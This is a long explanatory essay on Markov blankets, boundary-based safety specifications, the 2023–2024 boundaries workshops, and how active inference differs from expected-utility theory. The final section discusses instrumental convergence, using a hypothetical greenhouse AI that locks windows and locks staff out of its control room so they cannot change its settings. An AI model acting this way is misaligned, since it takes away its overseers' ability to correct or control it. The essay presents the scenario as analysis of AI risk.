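Beck and Ramstead cite many critics of Markov blankets, including Biehl, Aguilera, Bruineberg and Nave, but no alignment work. Zarncke cites a 2018 paper on blankets that Friston co-wrote, and mentions Possati's *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (2025), which replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a blanket exists with a score between 0 and 1 at each point in space. Zarncke also reports knowing of no program that uses blankets to find agents. Beck and Ramstead had published their code about nine months earlier, although they describe it as finding objects. The 2026 draft cites Friston but not Beck and Ramstead.

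The two sides did meet once, in the comments under Demski's post. A user named Jeff Beck, almost certainly Ramstead's co-author, wrote that blankets can move and exchange matter with their surroundings, and that an object is defined by its blanket's statistics rather than by the blanket alone. He added that the overlap of any set of blankets is also a blanket. Another reader disproved this with nine variables in a three-by-three grid, each influencing its neighbours to the right and below. The blankets of the two top corners share only the variable between them, and knowing its value leaves all the others connected. Beck and Ramstead's paper repeats the mistake in a caption, though the algorithm doesn't depend on it. Beck didn't mention an algorithm in either of his two comments, so alignment theorists would not have learned of one from the thread.

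## The boundaries workshops of 2023 and 2024

Jeff Beck and Abram Demski also met in person, at a small workshop in Austin in February 2024. It was one of four meetings in 2023 and 2024 where researchers tried to express boundaries, or active inference more broadly, in usable mathematics. Much of the demand came from David Dalrymple, who goes by davidad and directed the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. He wanted to prove that an AI would not violate people's boundaries, so he needed a definition precise enough to use in a proof.

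### Boundaries as a safety specification

In davidad's plan, the Open Agency Architecture, people and AI systems first build a mathematical model of the part of the world that an AI will affect. They then write a specification that lists, in the model's terms, what must not happen. The AI proposes a policy (a rule for choosing its actions) and a proof that, if the model is right, the policy keeps the probability of those events below an agreed limit. The policy runs only if a separate program confirms the proof.

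Suppose an AI will fly delivery drones over a town, and the chance of hitting anyone in ten years must be at most one in a thousand. If the proof shows that the chance on any day is at most one in ten million, whatever the wind, then the chance over 3,650 days is at most 0.000365, and the AI's policy meets the limit. The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If the model leaves out kites, the proof doesn't cover what happens when a drone encounters one.

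A collision is easy to define, but a more general AI could hurt people in too many ways to list. davidad hopes that prohibitions on crossing boundaries would cover most of them. The main boundaries would be around people, though he would also give some protection to animals, institutions and nations. His "deontic feasibility hypothesis" is that such prohibitions could make an existential catastrophe very unlikely without the AI having to learn much ethics.

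He doesn't expect boundaries to cover everything. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a written dialogue from shortly before the Austin workshop, he agreed with Chris Lakin, the workshop's main organizer, that people might have to specify clean air and water separately. He wanted to formalize rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. On the last point, he worried that a very capable AI might predict people so well that it would treat them like scripted characters in a video game. A specification could use boundaries to pick out the people and require the AI to treat them as players.

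Lakin wrote that if an AI had a detailed scan of someone's brain and could simulate it, that person would no longer be sovereign from the AI's perspective, and the idea of a boundary would no longer apply. If he is right, the definition would fail for the AIs that people most need protection from.

### Surgery, toxins and other hard cases

A critic quoted davidad's views on medicine in *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, a LessWrong discussion. davidad thought his system could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because cancer grows inside a person's Markov blanket. Protection would therefore depend on where a disease starts. Most cervical cancers begin with a virus caught from someone else, so an AI following this rule might have to prevent the infection but ignore the tumour.

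Medical treatment is a problem too. davidad told Lakin that an overzealous AI might stop a surgeon's blade even if the patient had agreed to the operation. He hoped Critch could solve this with "boundary protocols", which would specify when a crossing is acceptable, as it is between Critch's two paramecia. davidad considered protocols strictly better than plain boundaries, if they worked, but didn't see how to fill in the mathematics. Consent can't be the whole answer, since Lakin held that it doesn't always cancel a violation.

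A commenter on the dialogue asked which toxins, and how much of them, one person can expose another to before it counts as a violation. Carbon dioxide from our breath and smoke both enter other people's lungs, so the rule needs a threshold. Critch's measure of infiltration can't provide one because it measures information rather than harm. If a poison has a one in a thousand chance of reaching someone, knowing whether it did adds at most 0.011 bits, however deadly the poison is. A harmless draught that constantly changes the person's skin temperature could add far more.

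The same commenter asked when a fetus or baby gets a boundary of its own, and whether euthanasia always violates a boundary. The commenter suggested using law, custom or preference to choose among possible boundaries, as people already do for property and towns. This is sensible and suits davidad's plan, in which people help build the AI's model of the world. But the AI would then have to ask people what they value, which Critch had hoped to avoid.

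The critic who quoted davidad argued that most people would approve of killing Hitler in 1940, a harder case for any absolute rule against crossing boundaries. Lakin wondered whether the theory should minimize the total number of violations instead, but he disliked how close that came to utilitarianism. An AI specified that way might have to kill an innocent person to prevent two murders, which an absolute rule would forbid.

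### San Francisco and Austin

The first meeting was a working group called "Formalising Boundaries Empirically", part of a workshop in San Francisco on 10 and 11 July 2023. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports early-stage technology, held the workshop at the Internet Archive. *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* (Duettmann, Peterson and Miller, 2023) lists Lakin among the participants and the Filecoin Foundation and the software company Agoric among the sponsors. Evan Miyazono, who later organized the boundaries workshops with Lakin, gave a talk there on the Open Agency Architecture.

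The group discussed two approaches: finding boundaries with Markov blankets, by looking at which variables are correlated, and describing boundaries so that people could understand and respect them. Possible applications included video games, computer security and biology. The group also suggested reinforcement learning with human feedback, which trains an AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. The group's proposal was not among the three that the workshop chose as winners.

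Lakin then set out to hold a meeting on boundaries alone. In *Apply to the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop for AI Safety*, Lakin (2023) invited people who knew about active inference, computer security, embedded agency or the channels that connect living cells. His open problems included formally defining a boundary protocol and freeing Critch's definition from physical time. Critch's mathematics uses one clock for the whole world, which davidad called "clearly inadequate". davidad preferred a partial order, which puts events in order only if they are causally connected. He thought Garrabrant's approach, which drew on work on logical uncertainty, was better still but even harder to work out.

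The Conceptual Boundaries Workshop ran from 10 to 12 February 2024. Lakin lists thirteen participants, including himself, Miyazono, davidad, Critch, Garrabrant and Demski. Only Beck and Manuel Baltieri had published work on active inference, and Baltieri had also written the critique of Friston blankets with Bruineberg. The Foresight Institute, the investor Blake Borgeson and the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports AI safety work, paid for the meeting.

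Lakin (2023) planned to divide the work between "chefs", who had thought about boundaries for years, and "cooks", who would carry out the projects the chefs chose. He wanted $40,000 to pay four cooks for a month each, so work could begin as soon as the workshop ended. In his application on the funding site Manifund, he promised to return the money if no interesting project emerged. But by January 2024, the people he had invited already seemed to have research funding, and he was more interested in paying for a second workshop, which davidad had asked him to organize.

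He got the $40,000 in February from Scott Alexander, the blogger who had struggled to understand Friston in 2018. In his April update, Lakin wrote that the grant was for "boundaries projects and workshops" but didn't name a cook or project that it paid for. The Austin meeting also produced few written results, and the organizers set aside a day for writing at the next one.

### Four days with category theorists

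The main programme of the Mathematical Boundaries Workshop ran in Berkeley from 11 to 14 April 2024, four days rather than the five Lakin had announced. In January he had estimated that the workshop would cost about $75,000, and at most $93,392. Few people from the Austin workshop returned, and davidad, whose plan had prompted the meeting, could not come. Miyazono moderated at first, though he doubted that he knew enough mathematics. He credited Baltieri and Brendan Fong of the Topos Institute with taking over.

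Miyazono estimated that about 40% of the participants were most likely to attend conferences on applied category theory, another 40% conferences on artificial life, and the remaining 20% interdisciplinary events. Category theory studies how mathematical structures relate and combine, while researchers in artificial life recreate lifelike behaviour in software, chemistry and robots. The estimate suggests that the mathematics brought in people whose main field was neither active inference nor alignment, but because it is about conferences, we can't tell from it how many participants came from either field.

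On the Friday, Nathaniel Virgo gave a talk on control theory, including the good regulator theorem (roughly, that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it). The others liked it so much that they spent the rest of the workshop on related ideas. One group tried to generalize the law of requisite variety, according to which a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. Another group went through Virgo's talk word by word.

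Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* is a participant's account of that exercise. The group listed Virgo's key terms and symbols, including a map h from E × A to E × A. Virgo was thinking of E and A as sets, and of h as a function from pairs of elements to pairs of elements. Other participants were translating the same symbols into different branches of category theory without saying so, so they were negotiating the meanings of words such as "system" while they appeared to be discussing boundaries. The account recommends that organizers fix the meanings of basic terms before the next workshop, and calls these choices "ontological commitments".

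The group proposed definitions from double categorical systems theory, a framework by the mathematician David Jaz Myers. Every system has an interface, which specifies how the system can connect to others. An interaction connects several interfaces to make a new one, and applying it to the systems that have those interfaces makes a larger system. For example, a thermometer takes in temperature and puts out a signal, and a heater takes in a signal and puts out heat. Connecting them makes one system that takes in temperature and puts out heat.

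These definitions are useful for assembling known parts. An AI that has to protect people faces the reverse problem, because it starts with a whole world and has to find the people in it. The group had not yet defined "time" or "part of the system", and had not reached "boundary" or "boundary violation".

### Gliders and the same individual

A Thursday session discussed a problem similar to Demski's objection about moving agents. Biehl's *Gliders and similar phenomena in (categorical) systems theory* uses the glider, a small pattern in the Game of Life, as a simple model of things that move, appear and disappear, as organisms and computers do. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a fixed rule. Every four steps, a glider returns to its original shape one cell away diagonally, so it seems to travel although no cell moves.

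The glider and its environment cannot be modelled in the obvious way, as two machines that split the whole grid between them and pass signals to each other. Biehl labels the machines' parts V, A, P and E, the same letters Critch uses. A fixed pair of machines exists for as long as the grid does, but this pair would have to begin and end with the glider. The split would also need a function that takes the state of the grid and returns the state of the glider, and Biehl shows that no such function exists.

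His example is a grid with two gliders, one of which already has the position and shape that the other will have 17 steps later. If we are following one of the gliders and see only this grid, we can't tell which one it is without knowing what happened before.

This weakens Critch's defence that his boundary can move because we calculate it from the present state of the world. The present state shows where the gliders are, but it may not show which one we have been following. The problem is milder for people, because an AI could use their differences to recognize them, but it could be serious for identical copies of a program. Biehl suggests using methods from category theory that let the connections between systems change over time. He thinks these might handle movement, but he thinks systems that appear, grow or copy themselves need further research.

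### Skins and survivable states

The most useful idea to come out of Berkeley was Miyazono's informal observation that people had been using "boundary" for two different things. One is a membrane, which separates an agent's body from its environment and need not be made of matter. The other, which he called a "viability regime" or "margin", separates the states in which an agent does well from those in which it does badly. A person's skin is a membrane, while the range of body temperatures she can survive is a viability regime.

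An AI could kill someone by overheating her house without breaking her skin, whereas a surgeon breaks the skin to keep her alive. A rule that protected viability would permit the surgery. It would also handle toxins better, since breathing near someone doesn't push her out of the range in which she can live, and it would give the AI a reason to treat cancer. But it would also allow the AI to operate against her wishes or keep her healthy under sedation, so davidad would still need something else to protect autonomy.

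Active inference already has a place for both ideas, in its Markov blankets and its prior preferences.

Miyazono also described a problem for anyone who combines several scientific models. An AI may have separate models of a town's water pipes and the human body, with no people in the first and no pipes in the second. If the AI puts lead into the water, the violation is visible only in the model of the body. He wanted a method that would reliably take a violation specified in one model and identify it in another.

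### From boundaries to active inference

The fourth meeting was about active inference itself. Sophie Libkind and David Spivak hosted ACT2Infer at the Topos Institute in Berkeley from 18 to 20 September 2024, with funding from the entrepreneur Emmett Shear. According to Topos Institute's *ACT2Infer*, the aim was to clarify the principles of active inference using category theory. The ten participants discussed topics from toy models to governance and identity, and each gave a five-minute talk at the end.

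Of the ACT2Infer participants, only Adam Goldstein and Alex Zhu had also been in Austin. Critch, Garrabrant, Demski, davidad, Beck and Baltieri did not take part. The stated aim also doesn't mention AI safety, so ACT2Infer is better evidence of contact between active inference and mathematics than between active inference and alignment.

### What came of the workshops

In a comment on Lakin's April 2024 update, a reader named Eli asked what came of the Berkeley workshop. The technical results were modest. Biehl's note states a problem clearly and explains why one solution fails, and the Topos account proposes a vocabulary. Neither proves a theorem about boundaries or defines a violation, and the surgeon's case remains unresolved.

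After the workshop, Miyazono, Baltieri and Fong discussed continuing it, and the organizers looked for funding to work on the open problems. Miyazono warned that the questions from Berkeley could lead far from Critch's original formulation. Virgo and Biehl returned to some of those questions on a panel at a later workshop in Kyoto, and Baltieri and colleagues later proved theorems about controllers and their models.

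Other work on related subjects continued, but its connection to the workshops is uncertain. *Nondeterministic behaviours in double categorical systems theory* (Wang, 2025) extends Myers's framework to systems whose present state does not determine their next one. A Berkeley group had also discussed nondeterminism, but a shared topic is weak evidence of influence. Beck's 2025 paper with Ramstead on moving blankets cites no alignment work, although Beck had spent three days with Critch, Garrabrant and Demski in 2024.

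By April 2025, Miyazono's organization, Atlas Computing, was pursuing other projects. In *Atlas Computing updates*, Miyazono (2025) reported growing interest in controls on computing hardware and in using AI to verify software, and some early interest in formalizing other policies for AI systems to follow.

davidad's programme changed direction as well. Lakin had reported in April 2024 that it had more than $74 million to spend over four years. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explained that general AI systems had improved faster than expected. The programme would therefore stop investing in specialized AI systems that use its mathematical tools and concentrate on the tools themselves. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it now plans to apply them to cybersecurity, and Nora Ammann has taken over as director while davidad has become a technical adviser.

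Cybersecurity is an easier place to start, because programmers can decide which parts of a system may read or change its memory. Lakin's call for the Austin workshop had already proposed enforcing such boundaries with cryptography and formal proofs. ARIA is taking proposals for a small number of grants under the programme until 31 October 2026.

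## Goals as predictions and goals as utilities

Active inference and expected-utility theory are different theories, even though prior preferences are probabilities and we can turn any probability into a utility by taking its logarithm. A bet with two outcomes is enough to show the difference.

### How active inference scores a plan

The score, expected free energy, adds two penalties. For a plan π,

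G(π) = KL[Q(o|π) || C(o)] + E_Q[H(o|s)]

Here Q(o|π) is the probability the agent predicts for each outcome if it follows the plan, and C(o) gives its prior preferences over outcomes. The divergence between them is the plan's risk. H(o|s) is the entropy, or average surprisal, of the observations that a hidden state produces. Its average over the states the agent expects to visit is the plan's ambiguity. Plans with a lower sum of risk and ambiguity are better.

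Ambiguity penalizes places where the senses are unreliable. In the earlier rabbit example, the sound misleads the rabbit one time in five, so the ambiguity is 0.50 nats with or without a fox (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). On a windy hill where the rabbit hears a rustle half the time, whether or not there is a fox, the ambiguity is 0.69 nats. If the risk were the same in both places, the rabbit would avoid the hill.

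Now suppose there is no ambiguity, and an agent has a preference of 0.8 for a good outcome and 0.2 for a bad one. One plan gives the good outcome for certain, and its risk is ln(1/0.8), or 0.223 nats. Another plan gives the good outcome nine times in ten, and its risk is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.037

The agent therefore takes the gamble, although the certain plan is at least as good however the gamble turns out. An expected-utility maximizer with u = ln C takes the certain plan, and so does the active inference agent if the preferences are 0.999 and 0.001.

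| Preferences | Plan | Expected utility | Entropy of outcomes | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | Certain | −0.223 | 0 | 0.223 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | Nine in ten | −0.362 | 0.325 | 0.037 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | Certain | −0.001 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | Nine in ten | −0.692 | 0.325 | 0.367 |

In every row, expected free energy is minus the expected utility, minus the entropy of the outcomes. So this agent maximizes expected utility plus a bonus for outcomes it can't predict.

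Active inference researchers justify the bonus in two ways. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) describe it as keeping options open. That seems wrong for this bet, because the plan already fixes what the agent will do and chance alone decides the outcome. The other description is curiosity. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) proves that expected free energy also equals minus the expected information gain, minus the expected utility. When there is no ambiguity, the information gain is the entropy of the outcomes. An agent with the certain plan has nothing to learn, while the gambler learns 0.325 nats from seeing the outcome but can't use that information.

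With the example's prior preference of 0.8 for the good outcome, the best possible plan gives that outcome exactly eight times in ten and scores zero, so the agent aims for the bad outcome one time in five. This is reasonable for something like body temperature, which ought to vary within a range, but very odd for a surgeon's success rate. To make the agent choose the certain plan over the gamble, a modeller has to raise the preference above about 0.963. Even at 0.999, a plan that fails once in a thousand times scores better than one that never fails, though only by 0.001 nats.

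### When the two theories agree

The two sets of preferences in the table could come from the same rewards. Da Costa and colleagues turn rewards into preferences by making C proportional to exp(βR), where R is the reward and β sets how strongly it attracts the agent. If the good outcome has a reward of 1 and the bad one 0, then β = 1.39 gives preferences of 0.8 and 0.2, and β = 6.91 gives 0.999 and 0.001. In effect, the agent maximizes expected reward plus entropy divided by β. The gamble lowers expected reward by 0.1, but its entropy adds 0.23 at the lower β and 0.05 at the higher one, so the agent takes the gamble only at the lower β.

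As β grows without limit, the entropy bonus shrinks to zero. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in this limit, the plan with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward, and entropy only decides between plans with equal expected reward. When β is finite, doubling it can change what an active inference agent does, whereas doubling all of a maximizer's utilities doesn't change its behavior. Prior preferences therefore specify how the agent trades off expected reward against uncertainty about the outcome, which a utility function does not.

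Another difference arises in planning several steps ahead, because the standard active inference algorithm scores whole sequences of actions, fixed in advance. Suppose a rabbit can run to a fork, where it will see which of two equally likely burrows is open, or to a third burrow that is open seven times in ten. A rabbit that went to the fork and looked before choosing would always get in. But the sequences "fork, then left" and "fork, then right" each work only half the time, so the standard algorithm sends the rabbit to the third burrow, however large β is.

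Da Costa and colleagues accordingly find that, in the limit, the standard algorithm is guaranteed to maximize reward only when it plans one step ahead. A newer algorithm, sophisticated inference, assumes that the agent will choose well at later steps, given what it observes along the way. In the same limit, it coincides with backward induction, the classic method of working out the best decisions from the last step to the first. These proofs assume that the agent already knows how the world responds to its actions.

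The two theories agree at any β in a deterministic world. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) shows that if each action leads to exactly one state, which the agent can observe, the entropy term vanishes. The recursive form of expected free energy then becomes ordinary reward maximization, with ln C as the reward.

In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, Leventov bases his claim that active inference contains reinforcement learning, but not the reverse, on results like these from a 2022 paper by Barp and colleagues. He is right about the formulas, but adding a term to a formula always produces one that contains the original as a special case, so we can't infer from this whether real agents need the extra term.

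He is also right about the reverse if utilities depend only on outcomes. With preferences of 0.8 for the good outcome and 0.2 for the bad one, the agent scores the good outcome at 0.223, the bad outcome at 1.609, and a lottery that gives the good outcome eight times in ten at zero. Lower scores are better, so the agent prefers the lottery to either outcome. An expected-utility maximizer can't have this preference, because the value of a lottery always lies between the values of its outcomes. A designer could reproduce the choice with a utility that depends on the agent's probabilities as well as on outcomes, but standard expected-utility theory doesn't allow that.

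In *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* (2025), Friston, Parr and colleagues treat this dependence on beliefs as an advantage. They argue that an agent should optimize a score for beliefs because its internal states encode beliefs, and that reward maximization is therefore suboptimal from a Bayesian point of view. But this takes expected free energy as the standard for what is best. Someone who simply wants the good outcome could call the gambler in the example suboptimal.

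In an exchange with Kulveit, Demski concluded that the choice between the formalisms was a question of taste when predicting what people do. He had seen several proposals for extending predictive theories of the brain to action, and at least one could reproduce expected-utility planning perfectly. Kulveit thought one prediction could distinguish the formalisms, namely that people will tend to act in ways that prove their models right, even when this harms them. Demski thought this might be because people gain socially from appearing to be right, so he suggested looking for the effect in animals that don't live in groups. An experimenter could make an animal believe it was doing worse at a task than it was, and then correct the feedback. If its performance fell to the level it had believed it was at, it would seem to be reducing prediction error at the expense of reward. Demski listed several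 ways the result could mislead, but such an experiment is a better way to decide than comparing formulas.

### Where the score comes from

Active inference researchers used to justify expected free energy by arguing that agents minimize variational free energy now, so they must also minimize it in the future. Since agents don't know the future, the argument went, they have to work with an expected value. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020), by Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley, argues that this reasoning doesn't lead to the usual formula for expected free energy.

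They set two conditions for a free energy of future observations. Minimizing it should bring the agent's beliefs closer to the correct posterior, and it should bound the surprisal of the agent's future observations. They found a quantity that meets both conditions and called it the free energy of the future. According to Millidge's thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), expected free energy doesn't meet them.

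The important difference is the sign of one term. Information gain, the amount by which the agent expects its beliefs to change, raises the free energy of the future and lowers expected free energy. We should expect it to raise the free energy of the future, because variational free energy also penalizes beliefs for moving away from their priors. A rabbit that minimized the free energy of the future would have a reason not to look out of its burrow, since looking might change its beliefs. If Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley are right, the curiosity of active inference agents doesn't follow from minimizing free energy over time and had to be added to the objective.

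Many later writers acknowledge the gap. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) states that expected free energy is not the expected value of a variational free energy, and notes that some surveys and tutorials adopt the formula without trying to justify it. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020) avoids the problem by starting from a different objective. Its agents minimize the divergence between their predictions and a generative model that the designer has biased towards the outcomes the agents should seek.

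In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues tried to derive the four formulas in common use from a single definition. They found that a researcher has to choose between two definitions. The first measures risk by comparing predicted and preferred observations. All four formulas follow from it, two of them as upper bounds, but nobody has rigorously justified it. The second compares predicted and preferred hidden states. It has a justification, which assumes that the agent will reach its preferred distribution, but the formula with information gain doesn't follow from it.

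The derivation of all four formulas also restricts what an agent can prefer. Champion and colleagues use preferences of 0.8 and 0.2 over two observations, with senses that are right six times in ten. Suppose a rabbit hears silence with probability 0.6 when no fox is near and 0.4 when one is. It will hear silence between 40 and 60 per cent of the time, wherever it goes. If it prefers silence with probability 0.8, the implied preferences about foxes are impossible probabilities of 2 for "no fox" and −1 for "fox". A modeller can still build a working agent that has preferences only about sounds, or only about foxes. Problems arise when she wants an agent with both, or assumes that results about one kind of agent apply to the other.

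Friston and his colleagues now defend the score differently. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) says that its form comes from the version of the free-energy principle that deals with whole paths. According to Champion and colleagues, that derivation covers systems with almost no random fluctuations and nearly exact senses. Ambiguity is close to zero in such systems, and Friston and colleagues admit that the ambiguity term is redundant there. They keep it in applications so that agents will seek out unambiguous situations.

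That may be a good design choice, but the derivation doesn't support the ambiguity term in the cases where the term affects what the agent does. According to Barp and colleagues' result, agents with exact senses and no internal noise also behave like reinforcement learners that keep their actions varied. The derivation of active inference therefore seems firmest in the cases where active inference differs least from an existing method.

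A more practical defence is that the score combines two things statisticians already value, good decisions and informative experiments. *Active Inference with People* (2026) uses the score to design experiments that adapt to the participants. It adds the expected information gain to an expected utility, with ln C as the reward. An experimenter needs no physics to justify adding the two terms, but she could also give them different weights.

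### Learning to predict and learning to act

Byrnes's seventh argument in *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle* is that a brain can't use the same algorithm to learn to predict and to learn to act, even though he accepts that one equation can cover both. Someone who wrongly predicts that a ball will bounce sees what it does instead and can correct exactly that error, but when an action fails, she doesn't see which action would have worked. Learning to predict is therefore supervised learning, in which every attempt comes with the right answer, while learning to act is reinforcement learning. Byrnes also thinks that the two mostly happen in different parts of the human brain, with its world model centred on the cortex and its estimates of reward on the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain.

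Leventov agrees that brains and machines almost always implement the two separately, but argues that we should also study what the parts do together, as engineers do with a pair of neural networks that train against each other. He adds that perception exists to guide action, and quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth in support. This is a fair case for having both descriptions, but Byrnes was asking how the brain works, and Leventov mostly agrees with him about that.

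Byrnes's argument is a stronger objection to the slogan that perception and action are one process than to active inference algorithms. The algorithms already treat the two differently, since they use variational free energy for beliefs and expected free energy for plans. They also don't need to be shown the best action, because they can use a generative model to predict the consequences of untried actions. If the agent learns this model from experience, most of the learning is supervised, and the problem Byrnes describes returns only when the model is too poor or too large to plan with.

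### Wanting without expecting

In December 2024, Byrnes added his eighth argument, that we can want something without expecting it and expect something without wanting it. He calls this obvious and says he has never seen anyone in active inference deal with it in a way that made sense to him. Leventov's reply came out in March 2023, so it doesn't answer this argument, but it contains the kind of claim Byrnes objects to: "Goals are just beliefs about the future."

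The best answer I know of is in Champion and colleagues' paper, which doesn't mention Byrnes. They give the agent one distribution that forecasts what will happen under each plan and a separate target distribution that encodes what the agent wants. A person can then forecast rain at her wedding with probability 0.9, while her target gives rain a probability of 0.01. All her plans score badly because of the rain, but she can still choose the best of them, perhaps by hiring a tent. Champion and colleagues attribute the confusion to the many papers that write prior preferences and the model's actual predictions with the same symbol, P(o), and to some early papers that treated them as the same thing.

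This answers Byrnes about planning algorithms, but only by giving up the idea that a goal is a prediction. A target is a goal written as a probability distribution, and nobody has to believe it. A critic in the comments on Leventov's post asked why we shouldn't then use a utility function and avoid "mathematical reshuffling". Leventov said that real goals are almost never sharp, which supposedly leads back to a probability distribution. But utilities can rise and fall gradually too. The entropy term would have been a better answer, for anyone who thinks agents should have it.

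Byrnes's objection is harder to answer for other parts of the theory. In the account of movement, someone picks up a cup because she predicts that she will be holding it, and this prediction must outweigh the evidence of her empty hand. In the physical account, an agent's preferred states are the ones characteristic of the kind of thing it is, and Friston and colleagues still use "preferred" and "characteristic" interchangeably. But a man who has been in pain every day for twenty years is characteristically in pain and expects to be in pain tomorrow, though he doesn't prefer it. A defender could say that the relevant kind is a healthy human, but would then be choosing the reference class to fit what the man wants.

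In the same paper, rewards mark states that the agent will keep returning to, and punishments mark states it would never be found in. The paper's program for a small arcade game rules out moves into punished states, then looks for the shortest path to a rewarded one. Goals in this program are closer to a list of target states and forbidden states than to a prediction.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

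Demski has tried to keep goals separate from beliefs while using the idea that agents act by predicting. He wrote *FixDT*, short for "fixed-point decision theory", because a colleague wanted something to make up for Demski not engaging more with active inference. Garrabrant coined the name, and he and Eisenstat supplied many of the ideas.

The theory is about beliefs that affect their own truth. In *Harry Potter*, a traveller can walk through a wall to the magical railway platform only if she believes that she can. Demski represents what an agent knows about such cases as a function that takes the probabilities the agent might settle on and returns the ones that would then be accurate. Probabilities that the function returns unchanged are a fixed point. An agent that follows FixDT must settle on a fixed point, and if there are several, on the one with the highest expected utility. The traveller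 could consistently believe either that she will get through or that she will hit the wall. She prefers to get through, so she should believe that she will.

A robot can act in the same way. If an engineer wires a motor to respond to the robot's belief about whether the motor will turn on, the robot needs no separate command to start it. The robot's actions are events in the world that depend on its beliefs. Some active inference agents also lack a special category for their own actions. The agents in *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) have to infer what they have just done from what they observe, and in two simulated navigation tasks they performed almost as well as agents that knew their own actions.

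In FixDT, unlike in active inference, an agent's hopes don't distort its beliefs. If no fixed point makes the good outcome likely, the robot has to be pessimistic, but it still wants the good outcome. Byrnes's eighth argument therefore doesn't apply to FixDT.

Learning what one controls is difficult. Suppose that when the robot gives the motor a probability x of turning on, the true probability becomes ½ + ½∛(2x − 1). A belief of 0.6 makes the true probability 0.79, and a belief of 0.79 makes it 0.92, so experience pushes the robot towards certainty. Beliefs of 0, 0.5 and 1 are fixed points, which means that holding them makes them accurate, but only 0 and 1 attract nearby beliefs, while 0.5 repels them. If we replace the cube root with a cube, a belief of 0.9 makes the true probability 0.76, and a belief of 0.76 makes it 0.57, so the robot drifts towards 0.5. Demski suspects that agents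 can learn only the fixed points that attract. The robot sees whether the motor turned on, but never sees the probability. If it settles on a bad fixed point because it wrongly thinks that the good one is impossible, all its predictions will be accurate and it will never discover the mistake.

Demski then asks whether active inference could help by skewing beliefs towards success, which would make good fixed points attracting. He considers putting the skew in the motor. But the motor would then need information about which outcomes are good, and we might as well use it to make the decision, which returns us to ordinary decision theory.

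Demski also considers skewing the beliefs themselves. He imagines a news network whose forecasts of bank runs help cause them. There are always about 5% more runs than the network predicts, so its honest reporters keep raising their forecasts. The executives tell them to report 10% less than they believe. Demski objects that the reported numbers are no longer really probabilities, and that viewers may learn to add the 10% back.

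The force of the second objection depends on who or what receives the predictions. The skew could work well for moving an arm, because a muscle is unlikely to detect that the brain's predictions are optimistic. It could fail for a forecaster, a government or an AI whose predictions other people study. Demski similarly says, in general terms, that the idea will work in some cases but not in many of those that interest him.

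A later reviewer of the post didn't see why limiting agents to attracting fixed points was so bad, and sketched how such an agent might learn what it controls. The agent watches two switches. Its beliefs control one and a fair coin sets the other, but it doesn't know which is which. If one switch keeps following its beliefs while the other looks random, the agent comes to favour the right hypothesis and uses the switch it controls. The sketch is not a proof, and it fails for repelling fixed points.

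Demski ends by suggesting a way to treat belief and value as one thing after all. Active inference's optimism could be described as one more belief in the mixture, one that pushes the mixture towards good outcomes. Each belief would then have a value component, depending on which fixed points it pushes the mixture towards. Similarly, in a standard version of decision theory due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, the same preferences can fit more than one combination of probabilities and utilities, so an observer can't always separate what an agent believes from what it wants. Demski leaves open whether his own version could be useful.

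## Objections from active inference to the utility-maximizer picture of AI risk

Suppose an AI's only goal is to prove as many theorems as possible. It will prove more if it has more computers, so it has a reason to acquire them. It will prove fewer if someone switches it off or gives it a different goal, so it has a reason to stop them. An AI that wanted to cure malaria or collect stamps would have similar reasons, and if it were capable enough to act on them, it could be dangerous without wishing anyone harm.

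This argument is called instrumental convergence, because agents with very different goals end up wanting the same means. Together with the orthogonality thesis, it makes up the utility-maximizer picture of AI risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic statement in "The superintelligent will". *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites that paper alongside newer ones such as "Instrumental divergence", so philosophers are still arguing about it.

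Most of the objections from active inference come from *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022), a white paper from VERSES. It is mainly a plan for building AI, with little about AI takeover, but its account of intelligence conflicts with the utility-maximizer picture at several points.

### Wanting enough instead of more

Friston and colleagues want to replace "monothematic reward optimization" with satisfying many constraints at once. Their agent has some precise preferences, such as not being eaten, and some loose ones, such as preferring coffee in the morning but accepting tea. It does well when its observations stay within the limits these preferences set. An animal that regulates its temperature doesn't seek as much heat as possible, and an AI built the same way might have no reason to cover the planet in computers.

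Expected free energy gives this objection some support, because an agent scores best when outcomes occur exactly as often as it prefers. Suppose an AI runs a greenhouse, has a prior preference of 0.99 for the right temperature, and its observations are unambiguous. It gets the best possible score, zero, when the temperature is right 99% of the time. A maximizer would try to raise that rate, but this AI has no reason to.

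But now suppose the staff like to open the windows, so the temperature is right only 90 times in a hundred. The score is then 0.14, and the AI can bring it back to zero by locking the windows. If the staff also tend to change the AI's settings, it has the same reason to lock them out of the control room. So even an AI with a modest goal can have a reason to control people, because they disturb the temperature it is trying to maintain.

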